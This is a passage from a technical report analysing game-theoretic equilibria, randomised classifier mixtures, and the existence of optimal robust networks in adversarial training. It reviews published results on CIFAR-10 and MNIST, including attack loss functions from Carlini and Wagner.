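The argument needs some $-1$ inputs in the strip, and Pinot and colleagues ensure this by assuming that either label can occur anywhere. Real classes may be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, in which case a classifier that picks the nearer class never errs under attack and forms a pure equilibrium with an attacker who does nothing. The argument also needs a boundary. If $+1$ is the more likely label at every input, always answering $+1$ is the best reply to no attack, and no attack can change the outcome. This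 is also a pure equilibrium, which the theorem as stated does not account for.

### When attacking is free

Pinot and colleagues concede that an attacker who faces no penalty can be part of a pure equilibrium. In their example, each input is a single number, and the two classes are equally common. The $+1$ inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 1, and the $-1$ inputs follow one with mean −1, both with standard deviation 1. A classifier that splits them at 0 misclassifies 15.9% of unaltered inputs.

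With an attack radius of 0.5, the attacker moves every $+1$ input 0.5 to the left and every $-1$ input 0.5 to the right. The curves are now centred at 0.5 and −0.5, so 0 is still the best place to split them, and the error rate is 30.9%. The classifier therefore can't gain by changing alone, and neither can the attacker, because every input has already moved as far as it can towards the wrong side.

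Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium pathological because the attacker alters many inputs to no effect. If the attacker incurs any penalty for moving an input, it stops moving the $+1$ input at 3. The strip beside the boundary then contains no $+1$ inputs, so relabeling the strip would improve the classifier.

When the penalty weight $\lambda$ is small, the old pair of strategies is close to an equilibrium. The classifier's choice doesn't affect the penalty, so it still has no reason to switch. The attacker can gain at most $\lambda$ by switching, because $\Omega$ is at most 1, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ the gain is no more than one percentage point. Pinot and colleagues also infer from their theorem that an attack designed to work on every classifier must do strictly worse than one tailored to a known classifier. The missing equilibrium alone does not prove this, since it could also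 mean that one player has no best choice. In the bell-curve example, the difference between the two attacks is at most $\lambda$.

Pydi and Jog, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2021), find a pure equilibrium for two classes when the attack carries no penalty and the classifier may answer $+1$ on any measurable set, which in practice means any region one could describe. This does not contradict Pinot and colleagues, because the penalty changes whether an equilibrium exists. In the bell-curve example, the same pair of strategies is an equilibrium at $\lambda = 0$ but not at any higher value.

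The freedom to choose any region also matters, and networks with a fixed structure don't have it. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example. Half of all inputs are at 0 and have the label $-1$. The other half have the label $+1$ and are divided equally between the points −1 and 1. The attack radius is 1, and attacks carry no penalty. The classifier can choose only between network 1, which outputs $+1$ to the left of −0.5, and network 2, which outputs $+1$ to the right of 0.5.

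Each network misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered inputs and all of them under attack. The attacker moves both groups of $+1$ inputs to 0, where both networks output $-1$, and moves the $-1$ inputs to whichever side the network in use labels $+1$. Choosing between the networks by coin toss lowers the error rate under attack to 3/4, because the attacker has to guess which way to move the $-1$ inputs. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, for the same reason as the earlier game with one photograph.

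If the classifier can use any region, the game has a pure equilibrium in which the classifier always answers $-1$ and the attacker moves everything to 0. The error rate is 1/2. The attacker can't raise it because the answer never changes, and the classifier can't lower it because both labels are equally common at 0. This constant classifier is more robust than either network or the coin toss between them.

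### What the price does for a mixture

Pinot and colleagues prove in their second theorem that for any single classifier, some mixture of two classifiers has a lower payoff under the best attack. The best attack on a classifier $h_1$ empties a strip, and relabelling that strip gives a second classifier $h_2$. The mixture uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise, where $\alpha$ lies between $\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$ and 1.

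The mixture does better on the $-1$ inputs in the strip, misclassifying them only with probability $\alpha$, whereas $h_1$ always misclassifies them, even without an attack. The attacker could make the error certain again by pushing these inputs beyond the strip, but the penalty $\lambda$ would exceed the gain of $1-\alpha$. The mixture also does better on the $-1$ inputs that the attacker pushed into the strip against $h_1$, since the push now succeeds only with probability $\alpha$. It does no worse on the $+1$ inputs, so the payoff falls by $1-\alpha$ times the combined share of the two groups of $-1$ inputs.

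This guarantee disappears as the attacker's penalty $\lambda$ goes to zero. If the penalty is on the share of inputs moved, then $1 - \alpha$ must be smaller than $\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.01$ the proof guarantees less than one percentage point. At $\lambda = 0$ no value of $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. The theorem is therefore weak support for randomising against the usual attacker, who may change every input within the attack radius without penalty. Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both players randomise.

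### Mixed strategies on a finite data set

For networks of a fixed structure and a finite data set, Glicksberg's theorem (1952) guarantees that the game has a mixed Nash equilibrium if each player's set of pure strategies is compact and the payoff is continuous. A set of lists of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains its own edges.

The game of Gao and colleagues meets both conditions. The bounded parameters form a compact set, and so do the small cubes from which the attacker chooses. The network and all three surrogate losses are continuous, so the payoff is too. No penalty for attacking is necessary, and the number of classes doesn't matter.

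The proof approximates the game with finite games. Restricting each player to a grid of points in their strategy set gives a finite game, which has a mixed equilibrium by von Neumann's theorem. As the grids become finer, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a limit, by compactness. This limit is an equilibrium of the original game because, by continuity, a player who could gain by deviating from it could also gain by deviating from the equilibria on sufficiently fine grids, which is impossible.

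Each condition excludes something of interest. Without a bound on the parameters, scaling up the last layer could lower a negative margin loss indefinitely, and the classifier would have no best choice. The continuity condition excludes the count of errors, which jumps when an input crosses the boundary between two labels. If the data come from a distribution over infinitely many inputs, the attacker chooses a rule for all of them, and the set of all such rules is no longer compact when the distance between two rules is their largest disagreement. The theorem also doesn't give the number of networks the equilibrium mixture needs or a way to find them.

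### Data from a distribution, and the count of errors

Meunier and colleagues removed most of these limits. They let the attacker scatter the copies of a single input at random within the attack radius, so a strategy is a new distribution of the altered data. Scattering helps when the attacker has to commit first, as in their example with the $-1$ inputs at 0. It doesn't help an attacker who knows the classifier's probabilities, because one best point for each input does just as much damage.

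Let $P$ be a distribution over networks and $Q$ a distribution of altered data that the attacker can reach. If the loss is bounded and suitably continuous in the input, then

$$\inf_{P}\, \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{L}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(\overline{x}), y)\big] \ =\ \max_{Q}\, \inf_{P}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{L}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(\overline{x}), y)\big].$$

In other words, the game has the same value whichever player moves first (there is no duality gap). The loss must be upper semicontinuous, which allows it to jump upward at single points. The count of errors is upper semicontinuous as long as a tie between two labels counts as an error. The theorem also requires a non-negative loss, and adding a constant to the margin loss achieves this without changing the game.

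The proof uses a minimax theorem by Ky Fan that requires only one player's strategy set to be compact. The attacker's set is compact because no input can move further than $\varepsilon$, which keeps the altered distributions close to the original one, and because a limit of reachable distributions is itself reachable. The payoff is linear in both $P$ and $Q$ because it is an expected value. The theorem doesn't require the networks' parameters to be bounded.

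We write "inf" instead of "min" because the classifier may have no best mixture, only mixtures that come as close as we like to the best value. The attacker always has a best strategy $Q^*$. Meunier and colleagues call $Q^*$ together with a mixture within $\delta > 0$ of the best value an approximate Nash equilibrium. An exact equilibrium exists if the parameters form a compact set and the loss has no upward jumps as they vary. Networks with bounded parameters meet these conditions under a continuous surrogate loss, but not when the loss is the count of errors.

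### Learning a mixture

Meunier and colleagues also worked out how to find the best mixture when somebody has already trained $L$ networks and only their probabilities remain to be chosen. The worst-case average loss is then a convex function of those probabilities, so an algorithm can move steadily downhill without getting stuck. In each round it finds the best attack on the current mixture, measures each network's loss on the altered data, and shifts probability away from the networks that did badly. After $T$ rounds, the best mixture so far is within

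$$2\delta + 2M\sqrt{L/T}$$

of the optimum, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\delta$ limits the error in the losses measured on the attack. With four networks, errors as the loss and perfect attacks, a guarantee of two percentage points takes 40,000 rounds. Finding a perfect attack is also a hard problem in itself. Meunier and colleagues show that it is NP-hard in general even against a mixture of linear classifiers, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This is a warning about the experiments too, since their test attacks may fall well short of the best one.

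Meunier and colleagues trained the networks as well as their probabilities with a heuristic that has no such guarantee. It trains one network at a time on images altered to fool the whole mixture, and occasionally adjusts the probabilities. Such a mixture can beat its best member only if, on some inputs, an attacker can fool each network separately but not all of them with the same perturbation. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others too, which makes such inputs less likely.

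### Did the gains hold?

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks. They trained the first by adversarial training and the second in the ordinary way, on images altered to fool the first. The mixture uses the first network 80% of the time. They attacked the mixture with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in a direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back within the attack radius. They adapted PGD to the mixture and ran it for 100 steps at radius 8/255. CIFAR-100 contains photographs the same size as those in CIFAR-10, in 100 classes.

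| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under attack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 83% | 42% | 58% | 26% |
| Mixture of two | 80% | 55% | 56% | 40% |

The 13-point gain on CIFAR-10 overstates the benefit of randomising because it is measured against the network in the table's first row. The mixture's first network was a different one, chosen for its robustness, with 77% clean accuracy and 46% accuracy under attack. The mixture gained 9 points over that network.

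Even that figure is suspicious. On the 54% of images where the attack can fool the first network, the mixture is right at most 20% of the time. On the other 46%, it is right at least 80% of the time, rising to 100% only if the attack can't fool the second network either. If the attack could fool the second network on every image, the mixture's accuracy would be at most about 48%. To reach 55%, the second network would have to withstand the attack on at least four fifths of the images where the first one does. But the second network was trained only on a fixed set of altered images, with no adversarial training of its own, and an ordinary network in the same experiments scored zero under attack.

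Meunier and colleagues reported a smaller gain. They trained mixtures of up to four 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 and tested them with AutoPGD, a stronger version of PGD that sets its own step size. Under this attack, the mixtures were more than one percentage point more accurate than a single adversarially trained network, with no additional loss of clean accuracy. But they kept the better of two training runs for each set-up, and training took around four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

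They also noticed that testing with a weak attack can be misleading. A mixture of five networks did best against 20 steps of PGD at the end of its training, but by then its score against the stronger AutoPGD had fallen to 45.3%, from 47.6% about halfway through.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, compared both earlier methods with a new one. Their method improves all the networks in every round and multiplies each network's probability by a factor that shrinks as that network's loss grows. During training, the attacker adds random noise to each step so that it also plays a mixed strategy. Xie and colleagues prove that an idealised version in continuous time approaches a mixed equilibrium, but the proof doesn't cover the practical version with two to four networks.

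They largely followed the experimental set-up of Meunier and colleagues and ran AutoPGD twice, once to raise the cross-entropy and once to raise a rescaled margin loss. In the last two columns of the table, an image counts as correct only if it is classified correctly under each attack.

| | CIFAR-10, clean | Cross-entropy attack | Margin attack | Both attacks | CIFAR-100, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
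| One adversarially trained network | 80.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| Pinot and colleagues, 2 networks | 80.6% | 53.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| Meunier and colleagues, 4 networks | 79.2% | 50.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 24.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, 4 networks | 81.6% | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% | 25.5% |

The gain that Pinot and colleagues reported did not hold. Their mixture still scores best under the cross-entropy attack, which uses the kind of loss it was trained with, but under the margin attack it scores below a single network on CIFAR-10. The method of Meunier and colleagues roughly matches a single network on CIFAR-10 and gains one point on CIFAR-100. The new method gains 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100.

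Those last gains may be real, but the method's designers reported them, and four networks have four times as many parameters as one. The table has no comparison with a single network of the same total size, which would show whether any of the benefit comes from randomising. The gains are also small compared with the differences between models on RobustBench.

### A deterministic classifier from a richer class

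In the example with inputs at −1, 0 and 1, a single classifier outside the original pair did better than the coin toss. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that, with two classes, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one whose adversarial error rate is at least as low.

We can replace the random draw with a threshold. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers $+1$ on input $x$. For a number $t$ between 0 and 1, let $h_t$ answer $+1$ whenever $p(x) > t$. Take an input labelled $-1$, and let $s$ be the largest value of $p$ that the attacker can reach from it. Under attack, the randomised classifier errs on this input with probability $s$. The classifier $h_t$ errs exactly when $t < s$, which also has probability $s$ if we draw $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1. The same reasoning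 applies to inputs labelled $+1$, with the smallest reachable value of $p$. Averaged over all thresholds, the classifiers $h_t$ therefore have the same adversarial error rate as the randomised classifier, so at least one of them does at least as well as it does.

For the coin toss between the two networks, if $t$ is below 1/2, $h_t$ answers $+1$ wherever either network does, and under attack it errs on every input. If $t$ is 1/2 or above, $h_t$ answers $+1$ only where both networks do, which is nowhere, and it errs on half the inputs. These two error rates average to 3/4, the rate we found for the coin toss.

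The equality no longer holds when attacking carries a penalty, because an attacker who faces a mixture incurs the full penalty for only a chance of success. This theorem and the one by Pinot and colleagues can therefore both be true.

The better deterministic classifier usually does not have the fixed structure. A classifier that outputs $+1$ wherever either of two networks does has to run both and take the higher score. A single network about twice as wide can do this, since ReLU units can compute the larger of two numbers. We can therefore either draw one small network at random or run a larger one every time.

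With three or more classes, this replacement can fail. Suppose three inputs with different labels lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the attacker can move each by up to 0.55 in Euclidean distance. Any two inputs can reach a common point, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier gives each shared point only one label, so it can protect at most one input, and its error rate under attack is at least 2/3. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible labels at each shared point has an error rate of 1/2. Under the maximum norm, all three inputs could reach a common point, but a ring of five inputs has the same effect, with error rates of 3/5 for the deterministic classifier and 1/2 for the random one. So on a data set with ten classes, there is no general guarantee that a larger deterministic network can match every mixture.

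### Do distributions over networks matter in practice?

Mixtures of networks can be practical, although Gao and colleagues are right that people deploy one network rather than a distribution over many. Someone who can store four networks can pick one at random for each input, and each answer takes as long as it would with a single network, because only one runs. The main drawback is slower training. Xie and colleagues needed 3.19 seconds per step for four networks on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.72 for one.

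The objection is stronger against the equilibrium mixture itself, which may involve a vast number of networks. No theorem here shows that a mixture of four comes close to it. Small mixtures have so far gained about two points at best, and only when the attacker doesn't know which network was drawn and can't keep resubmitting the same picture. For most engineers, this is a modest gain for several times the training compute.

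Gao and colleagues' claim that Nash equilibria do not exist for networks with a fixed structure is too broad, though. Their own finite game has a mixed equilibrium. The claim is too broad even for pure strategies, since the linear classifier in the example from Bose and colleagues is a single-layer network and has a pure equilibrium. The theorem of Pinot and colleagues doesn't settle whether deeper networks have pure equilibria, because it concerns a much larger class of classifiers and an attacker who incurs a penalty. Anyone deploying a single network needs only the most robust network of the chosen structure, which is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium.

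## Does a best robust network of a given structure exist?

Infinitely many networks can have the same structure, and their adversarial losses might have no lowest value, just as the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no smallest member.

Gao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.5 that a best network exists if the loss is continuous and every parameter lies between $-E$ and $E$. Under these conditions, the game in which the classifier leads has a Stackelberg equilibrium $(\Theta^*, A^*)$, and $\Theta^*$ solves the adversarial training problem. This means that $R(\Theta^*) \le R(\Theta)$ for every $\Theta$ in $[-E, E]^K$, where $R(\Theta)$ is the adversarial loss of the network with parameters $\Theta$.

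### The proof

The published proof takes the limit of a sequence of networks and attacks and argues by contradiction. A quicker proof shows that $R$ is continuous.

Start with the logits. The inputs and parameters are bounded, and ReLU never enlarges the difference between two numbers, so each layer can magnify a small change in the parameters only by a limited factor. Hence there is a constant $\Delta$ such that changing $\Theta$ to $\Theta'$ moves the logits by at most $\Delta\|\Theta - \Theta'\|_2$, whatever the input. The loss changes by at most another constant, $\Psi$, times the change in the logits. Together,

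$$\big|\mathbf{L}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(\overline{x}), y) - \mathbf{L}(\mathcal{C}_{\Theta'}(\overline{x}), y)\big| \le \Psi\Delta\,\|\Theta - \Theta'\|_2 \quad \text{for every } \overline{x} \text{ and } y.$$

Functions with such a limit on their rate of change are called Lipschitz. For the cross-entropy and margin losses, $\Psi$ is $\sqrt 2$. For squared error, it depends on $B$, the largest absolute value a logit can take. Gao and colleagues give $2\sqrt m \max\{B,1\}$, which is slightly too small because a logit of $-B$ is $B+1$ away from a target of 1. $2\sqrt m\,(B+1)$ works, and the proof requires only that $\Psi$ be finite.

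Now bring in the attacker. Suppose the worst point in a cube causes a loss of 2 under $\Theta$, and the losses under $\Theta$ and $\Theta'$ never differ by more than 0.1. The same point causes a loss of at least 1.9 under $\Theta'$, so the maximum there is at least 1.9. The argument also works in reverse, so the two maxima differ by at most 0.1. Averaging over the data preserves this limit, which gives

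$$|R(\Theta) - R(\Theta')| \le \Psi\Delta\,\|\Theta - \Theta'\|_2.$$

So $R$ is continuous. The box is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set attains its minimum, so $\Theta^*$ exists. The attacker's reply exists for the same reason, since the loss is continuous in $\overline{x}$ and each small cube is closed and bounded, so each cube contains a point that maximizes the loss.

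### Why the proof needs no convexity and no mixtures

The argument works for any continuous function, convex or not, and $R$ is usually not convex. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $|x|$ as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, with first-layer weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units gives the weights −1 and 1 and the same function. Halfway between the two parameter vectors, both weights are 0 and the network outputs 0 everywhere. Two equally good networks can therefore have a useless one midway between them, which could not happen if $R$ were convex. A layer of 100 units has about $9 \times 10^{157}$ orderings, so $\Theta^*$ is practically never unique.

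In a pure Nash equilibrium, the classifier's parameters must both minimise $R$ and be a best reply to the single attack $A^*$. Without convexity, there may be no pair of parameters and attack that meets both conditions. Glicksberg's theorem avoids this problem by letting both players randomise. A Stackelberg equilibrium doesn't require the second condition, because the leader can't change its network after seeing the attack. In the earlier game with one photograph, network 1 and perturbation 1 form a Stackelberg equilibrium even though network 2 would have withstood perturbation 1.

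### What the attacker's rule may depend on

Because the attacker's rule in Gao and colleagues' game ignores the label, the game differs from adversarial training when an input can have two labels. Suppose every input is 0, both labels are equally likely, and the logits are $wx$ and $-wx$. At the attacked input $\overline{x}$, the margin loss is $-2w\overline{x}$ for label 1 and $2w\overline{x}$ for label 2. An attacker who must use the same $\overline{x}$ for both labels gets an average loss of 0, so every $w$ is equally good. An attacker who sees the label, as in adversarial training, can move the input left for one label and right for the other. This raises the average loss to $2|w|\varepsilon$, so only $w = 0$ is best. A best network exists in both games.

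We can fix the theorem by letting the attacker's rule depend on the label or by assuming that each input has only one label. The finite-sample game does not need this change because its attacker alters each labelled input separately.

The attacker may have several equally damaging perturbations to choose from. If it chooses erratically enough from one input to the next, the rule it follows is not measurable, and the average loss of a different network under this attack may be undefined. A fixed order of preference prevents this. Among the worst points, the attacker can take those with the smallest first entry, then among these the ones with the smallest second entry, and so on. The short proof works however the attacker chooses, because $R$ depends only on the size of the largest loss.

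### Why the box is essential

The box makes the theorem less general, although Gao and colleagues introduce it "without loss of generality". They define adversarial training as a minimisation over all of $\mathbb{R}^K$, where the theorem can fail for each of their three losses.

Suppose a two-class network labels every cube in a finite data set correctly, with a worst margin loss of −1 at each input. Multiplying the last layer by $c$ turns the cross-entropy into $\ln(1 + e^{-c})$, which is 0.31 for $c = 1$ and 0.000045 for $c = 10$. The loss approaches 0 as $c$ grows but never reaches it, because a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite logit. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2023), in *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?*, note that ordinary cross-entropy training lacks an optimum even with a single training example, whatever the architecture.

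As with network B in the earlier table, if a network's adversarial margin loss is negative, multiplying its last layer by ever larger numbers lowers the loss without limit, even if the network makes errors. The box stops this scaling when a last-layer parameter reaches $E$ or $-E$. So if the lowest margin loss is negative, at least one last-layer parameter of $\Theta^*$ equals $E$ or $-E$. Doubling $E$ then makes the lowest loss at least twice as negative, and a different network may become the best. The "optimal robust network" is optimal for a particular $E$, which does not depend on the images or the attack.

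The squared error penalises logits that are too large, so scaling does not help. An optimum can still be missing. Suppose inputs lie between −1 and 1, the label changes at 0, and there is no attack. The ideal logit for one class is a step from 0 to 1. Two hidden units can produce

$$n\,\text{ReLU}(x + 1/n) - n\,\text{ReLU}(x),$$

which is 0 up to $-1/n$, climbs to 1 at 0 and stays there. As $n$ grows, the average squared error falls towards 0. Reaching 0 would take a jump, and no ReLU network has one, so the weights grow without limit.

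A best network can also fail to exist when the limit function is continuous. In *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, Martinet and Bungert (2026) studied convergent sequences of networks of one size on a bounded, connected region. They proved that with one hidden layer, a continuous limit is again a network of that size. With two hidden layers of 4 and 6 units and at least two inputs, the limit can be a continuous function that only a larger network can compute. This disproved a conjecture by Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, who had shown that the problem does not arise when the weights are bounded. If we train the smaller network to match this limit function and its slopes, the error approaches zero without reaching it, and the parameters diverge.

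Engineers seldom confine the parameters to a box, but they often use weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. With cross-entropy or squared error, this restores the existence of a best network. Neither loss can be negative, so for very large parameters the penalty outweighs any reduction in loss, and the search can be confined to a bounded set. Le and colleagues warn that the compromise between loss and penalty may leave the loss high. For the margin loss, weight decay may not suffice. In a network with three layers of weights and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the margins by $c^3$ but the penalty only by $c^2$. If the network's adversarial margin loss is negative, the total still falls without limit as $c$ grows.

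### When several attacks are equally good

For some further results, Gao and colleagues assume that every network in the box has exactly one best attack. They call this assumption $A_1$ and argue that it holds for "generic" parameters under the margin loss. Around an input, this loss is made of flat pieces, and its highest point is usually a single corner.

As stated, the assumption covers every $\Theta$, but it fails at $\Theta = 0$. There, all logits are 0 for every input, so every perturbation is a best response. This case matters because $\Theta = 0$ is itself a best network if no network in the box has a negative adversarial margin loss.

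$A_1$ also fails throughout a region of the box with positive volume, so leaving out one point does not save the assumption. If the constants in the first layer are negative enough compared with the weights, every unit in that layer outputs 0 for all permitted inputs. The logits then don't depend on the input, and again all perturbations are equally good. The region has positive volume because small changes to the parameters do not alter this. A random choice of parameters could land there, though with thousands of inputs the chance is tiny.

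Theorem 3.5 does not use $A_1$. Gao and colleagues use $A_1$ to show that the best perturbation varies continuously with the input and the parameters, and that the set of all pairs of a network and its best attack is compact. They infer from this, without giving a proof, that the simultaneous game has a mixed equilibrium when the data come from a distribution. That inference is doubtful even where $A_1$ holds, because the best attack on a mixture need not be the best attack on any single network. The theorem of Meunier and colleagues covers this case without $A_1$, provided the attacker can choose the perturbation of each input at random.

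They also use the argument for $A_1$ to claim that the best network under the margin loss is generically unique. But a unique best attack on each network does not imply a unique best network, because swapping hidden units can change a network's parameters without changing its output.

### The same question for adversarial accuracy

On a finite sample, some network always has the highest adversarial accuracy. With 50,000 images, for example, accuracy can take only 50,001 values, so there is a largest value among those the networks achieve. This argument requires neither continuity nor the box.

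When the data come from a distribution, robust accuracy may have no maximum. The following example was constructed for this report. Each input is a single number, and the attack radius is 0.1. Half the inputs are at 0.9 and have label 1. The other half have label 2 and are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The classifier outputs 1 above a threshold $t$ and 2 below it. At $t$ itself the two labels tie, which Gao and colleagues count as an error.

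The attacker can move the input at 0.9 down to 0.8, so the classifier still classifies it correctly after an attack only if the threshold $t$ is below 0.8. It classifies an input with label 2 correctly after any attack if that input lies more than 0.1 below $t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Label 1 inputs that withstand attack | Label 2 inputs that withstand attack | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
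| 0.70 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.79 | 100% | 69% | 84.5% |
| 0.799 | 100% | 69.9% | 84.95% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 70% | 35% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 80% | 40% |

For a threshold $t$ between 0.1 and 0.8, the adversarial accuracy is $0.45 + t/2$. It approaches 0.85 as $t$ rises to 0.8 but drops to 0.35 at $t = 0.8$. No threshold reaches 0.85, and no deeper network can either. Protecting the input at 0.9 requires the network's first logit to be strictly higher than its second everywhere from 0.8 to 1. Because logits are continuous, the first must then also be higher slightly below 0.8, which exposes some inputs slightly below 0.7.

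The proof for surrogate losses fails here because the number of errors is not continuous in $\Theta$. If a network labels a whole cube correctly, the correct logit exceeds the others throughout the cube by at least some positive margin, so sufficiently small changes to $\Theta$ do not change the labels. But along a sequence of networks this margin may shrink to zero, leaving a tie in the limit. Adversarial accuracy can therefore drop suddenly at the limit, and a proof that a maximum exists has to rule this out.

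Changing how ties are treated does not solve the problem satisfactorily. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) uses the common rule that the label with the highest number wins. In the example, label 2 would then win at 0.8, and the input at 0.9 would still be lost. A rule in favour of label 1 would give a maximum of 0.85 at $t = 0.8$, but the problem would return if the names of the two classes were exchanged. If every tie counted as correct, a best network would exist in every box, but the network with $\Theta = 0$ would have an adversarial accuracy of 100%.

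The missing maximum matters more in theory than in practice. According to Gao and colleagues' theorem on margin loss and adversarial accuracy, some network attains the highest adversarial accuracy, but for this distribution none does. In practice, a threshold of 0.7999 comes within 0.005 percentage points of the unreachable 85%. A computer also stores each parameter with limited precision, so it can represent only finitely many networks, and one of them is the best. On a sample from the same distribution, the maximum exists, but the range of thresholds that reach it typically narrows as the sample grows. If the highest label 2 input below 0.7 is at 0.69, every threshold strictly between 0.79 and 0.8 is optimal. With 1,000 label 2 inputs, this interval is typically about 0.001 wide.

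### When any classifier is allowed

A classifier that may use any region can assign label 1 to points from 0.8 to 1, including 0.8, and label 2 to all others, which gives an adversarial accuracy of exactly 0.85. A larger class of classifiers can thus contain an optimum that networks can only approach.

Without an attack, the best classifier is the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more likely label. The most robust classifier of any kind is called the adversarial Bayes classifier. It is harder to construct because whether an attack on an input causes an error depends on the labels the classifier gives to all the points the attacker can reach from that input. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, prove that one exists for two classes if at least one class has a probability density, as the uniform class in the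 example does.

The proof describes a classifier by the region $A$ that it labels $+1$. Let $A^\varepsilon$ be the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of $A$. An input with label $-1$ is misclassified under attack exactly when it lies in $A^\varepsilon$. The proof takes a sequence of regions whose error rates under attack approach the lowest possible value. These regions may become ever more intricate and fail to converge. But every point of an enlarged region $A^\varepsilon$ belongs to a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ inside it, which rules out very fine detail. Some subsequence of the enlarged regions therefore converges except on a set of zero volume, where a class with a density has zero probability. The limit then yields a region that attains the lowest possible error rate.

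The version that Awasthi and colleagues first published, at NeurIPS 2021, did not require a density, and its theorem statements contained two errors. Later work found that the conclusion holds without one. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, states the result for two classes with no condition on the data, and adds that an optimal attack exists. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, prove existence for any number of classes, provided the classifier may give each label a probability. With two classes, a threshold turns such a classifier into an equally robust ordinary one, but with more classes this is not always possible, as the triangle of three inputs showed.

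These classifiers lack convexity too, but regions have a useful substitute. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes that if regions $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both optimal, so are their union and intersection. The parameters of two optimal networks have no similar property.

If a classifier can use any region of the input space, the set of inputs that an attacker can push into a badly behaved region may have no well-defined probability in the usual (Borel) sense. Defining the error rate then requires a wider notion of measurability. Networks with continuous logits avoid this problem because their worst-case loss is a continuous function of the input.

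Whether the attacker may move an input by exactly $\varepsilon$ also matters. García Trillos and colleagues consider two equally likely inputs with different labels, exactly $2\varepsilon$ apart. If the attacker can use the full radius, it can move both inputs to the midpoint, and no classifier has an error rate below 1/2. If every change must be strictly smaller than $\varepsilon$, some classifier makes no errors. They prove that the two versions give the same lowest error rate for all but countably many radii. In the threshold example, $t = 0.8$ would reach 85% under the stricter limit.

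A wider choice of functions does not remove the need for the box, because even this unlimited class may have no best classifier under a surrogate loss unless scores can be infinite. Frank gives the example of the exponential loss $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the score for the correct label. If every input has the label $+1$, only a score of $+\infty$ minimises the loss.

### How good is the best network, and who could find it?

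A best robust network exists for every structure, even one too small to be useful. Gao and colleagues trained two small networks on CIFAR-10 with the margin loss at radius 8/255. The one with three hidden layers reached an adversarial accuracy of 29.0%, and the one with four reached 40.1%. Theorem 3.5 does not show whether these figures are close to the best possible for their structures. Enlarging the structure can't raise the lowest adversarial loss, as long as the larger box contains a copy of every smaller network, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much the loss would fall.

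A small change in the data can also change the best achievable value abruptly. In an example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), the adversary can only just move inputs from three equally common classes to the same point, and the lowest adversarial error rate any classifier can achieve is 2/3. If the third class is slightly further from the other two, that rate drops to 1/3.

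In principle, one could use the Lipschitz bound to find a nearly best network by computing $R$ at every point of a fine enough grid over the box. For the one-hidden-layer network with 308,310 parameters, even a grid with ten values per parameter, which would be far too coarse, has $10^{308{,}310}$ points. Each evaluation would also require the exact worst perturbation of every input. Engineers instead start from random parameters and repeatedly adjust them to lower the loss under an approximate attack. The theorem does not bound how far above the minimum this procedure may stop.

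## Why does the attacker's search use the margin loss?

An attacker who moves after the network is trained has to search each small cube for a point that the network mislabels. Like the engineer, the attacker needs a continuous function to optimize instead of the error count, and some functions lead to errors more reliably than others.

### The attack of Carlini and Wagner

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven such functions to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the softened probabilities of a first. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

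Their attacker picks a target label $t$ and looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network answer $t$. Gradient descent cannot handle a condition on the label directly. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function $f$ that should be zero or less exactly when the label is $t$, and minimise

$$\|\delta\| + c\, f(x+\delta).$$

The constant $c$ weighs success against the size of the change. In the comparison, a binary search of 20 rounds set $c$ for each image, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each round. These are the results for five of the seven functions on 1,000 MNIST digits, with the target label picked at random. The size of the change is its Euclidean length, averaged over successful attacks only.

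| What $f$ is built from | Success rate | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| Highest other probability minus the target's | 44% | 3.22 |
| One half minus the target's probability | 55% | 4.03 |
| Highest other logit minus the target's | 100% | 3.47 |
| A smoothed version of the logit difference | 100% | 3.53 |

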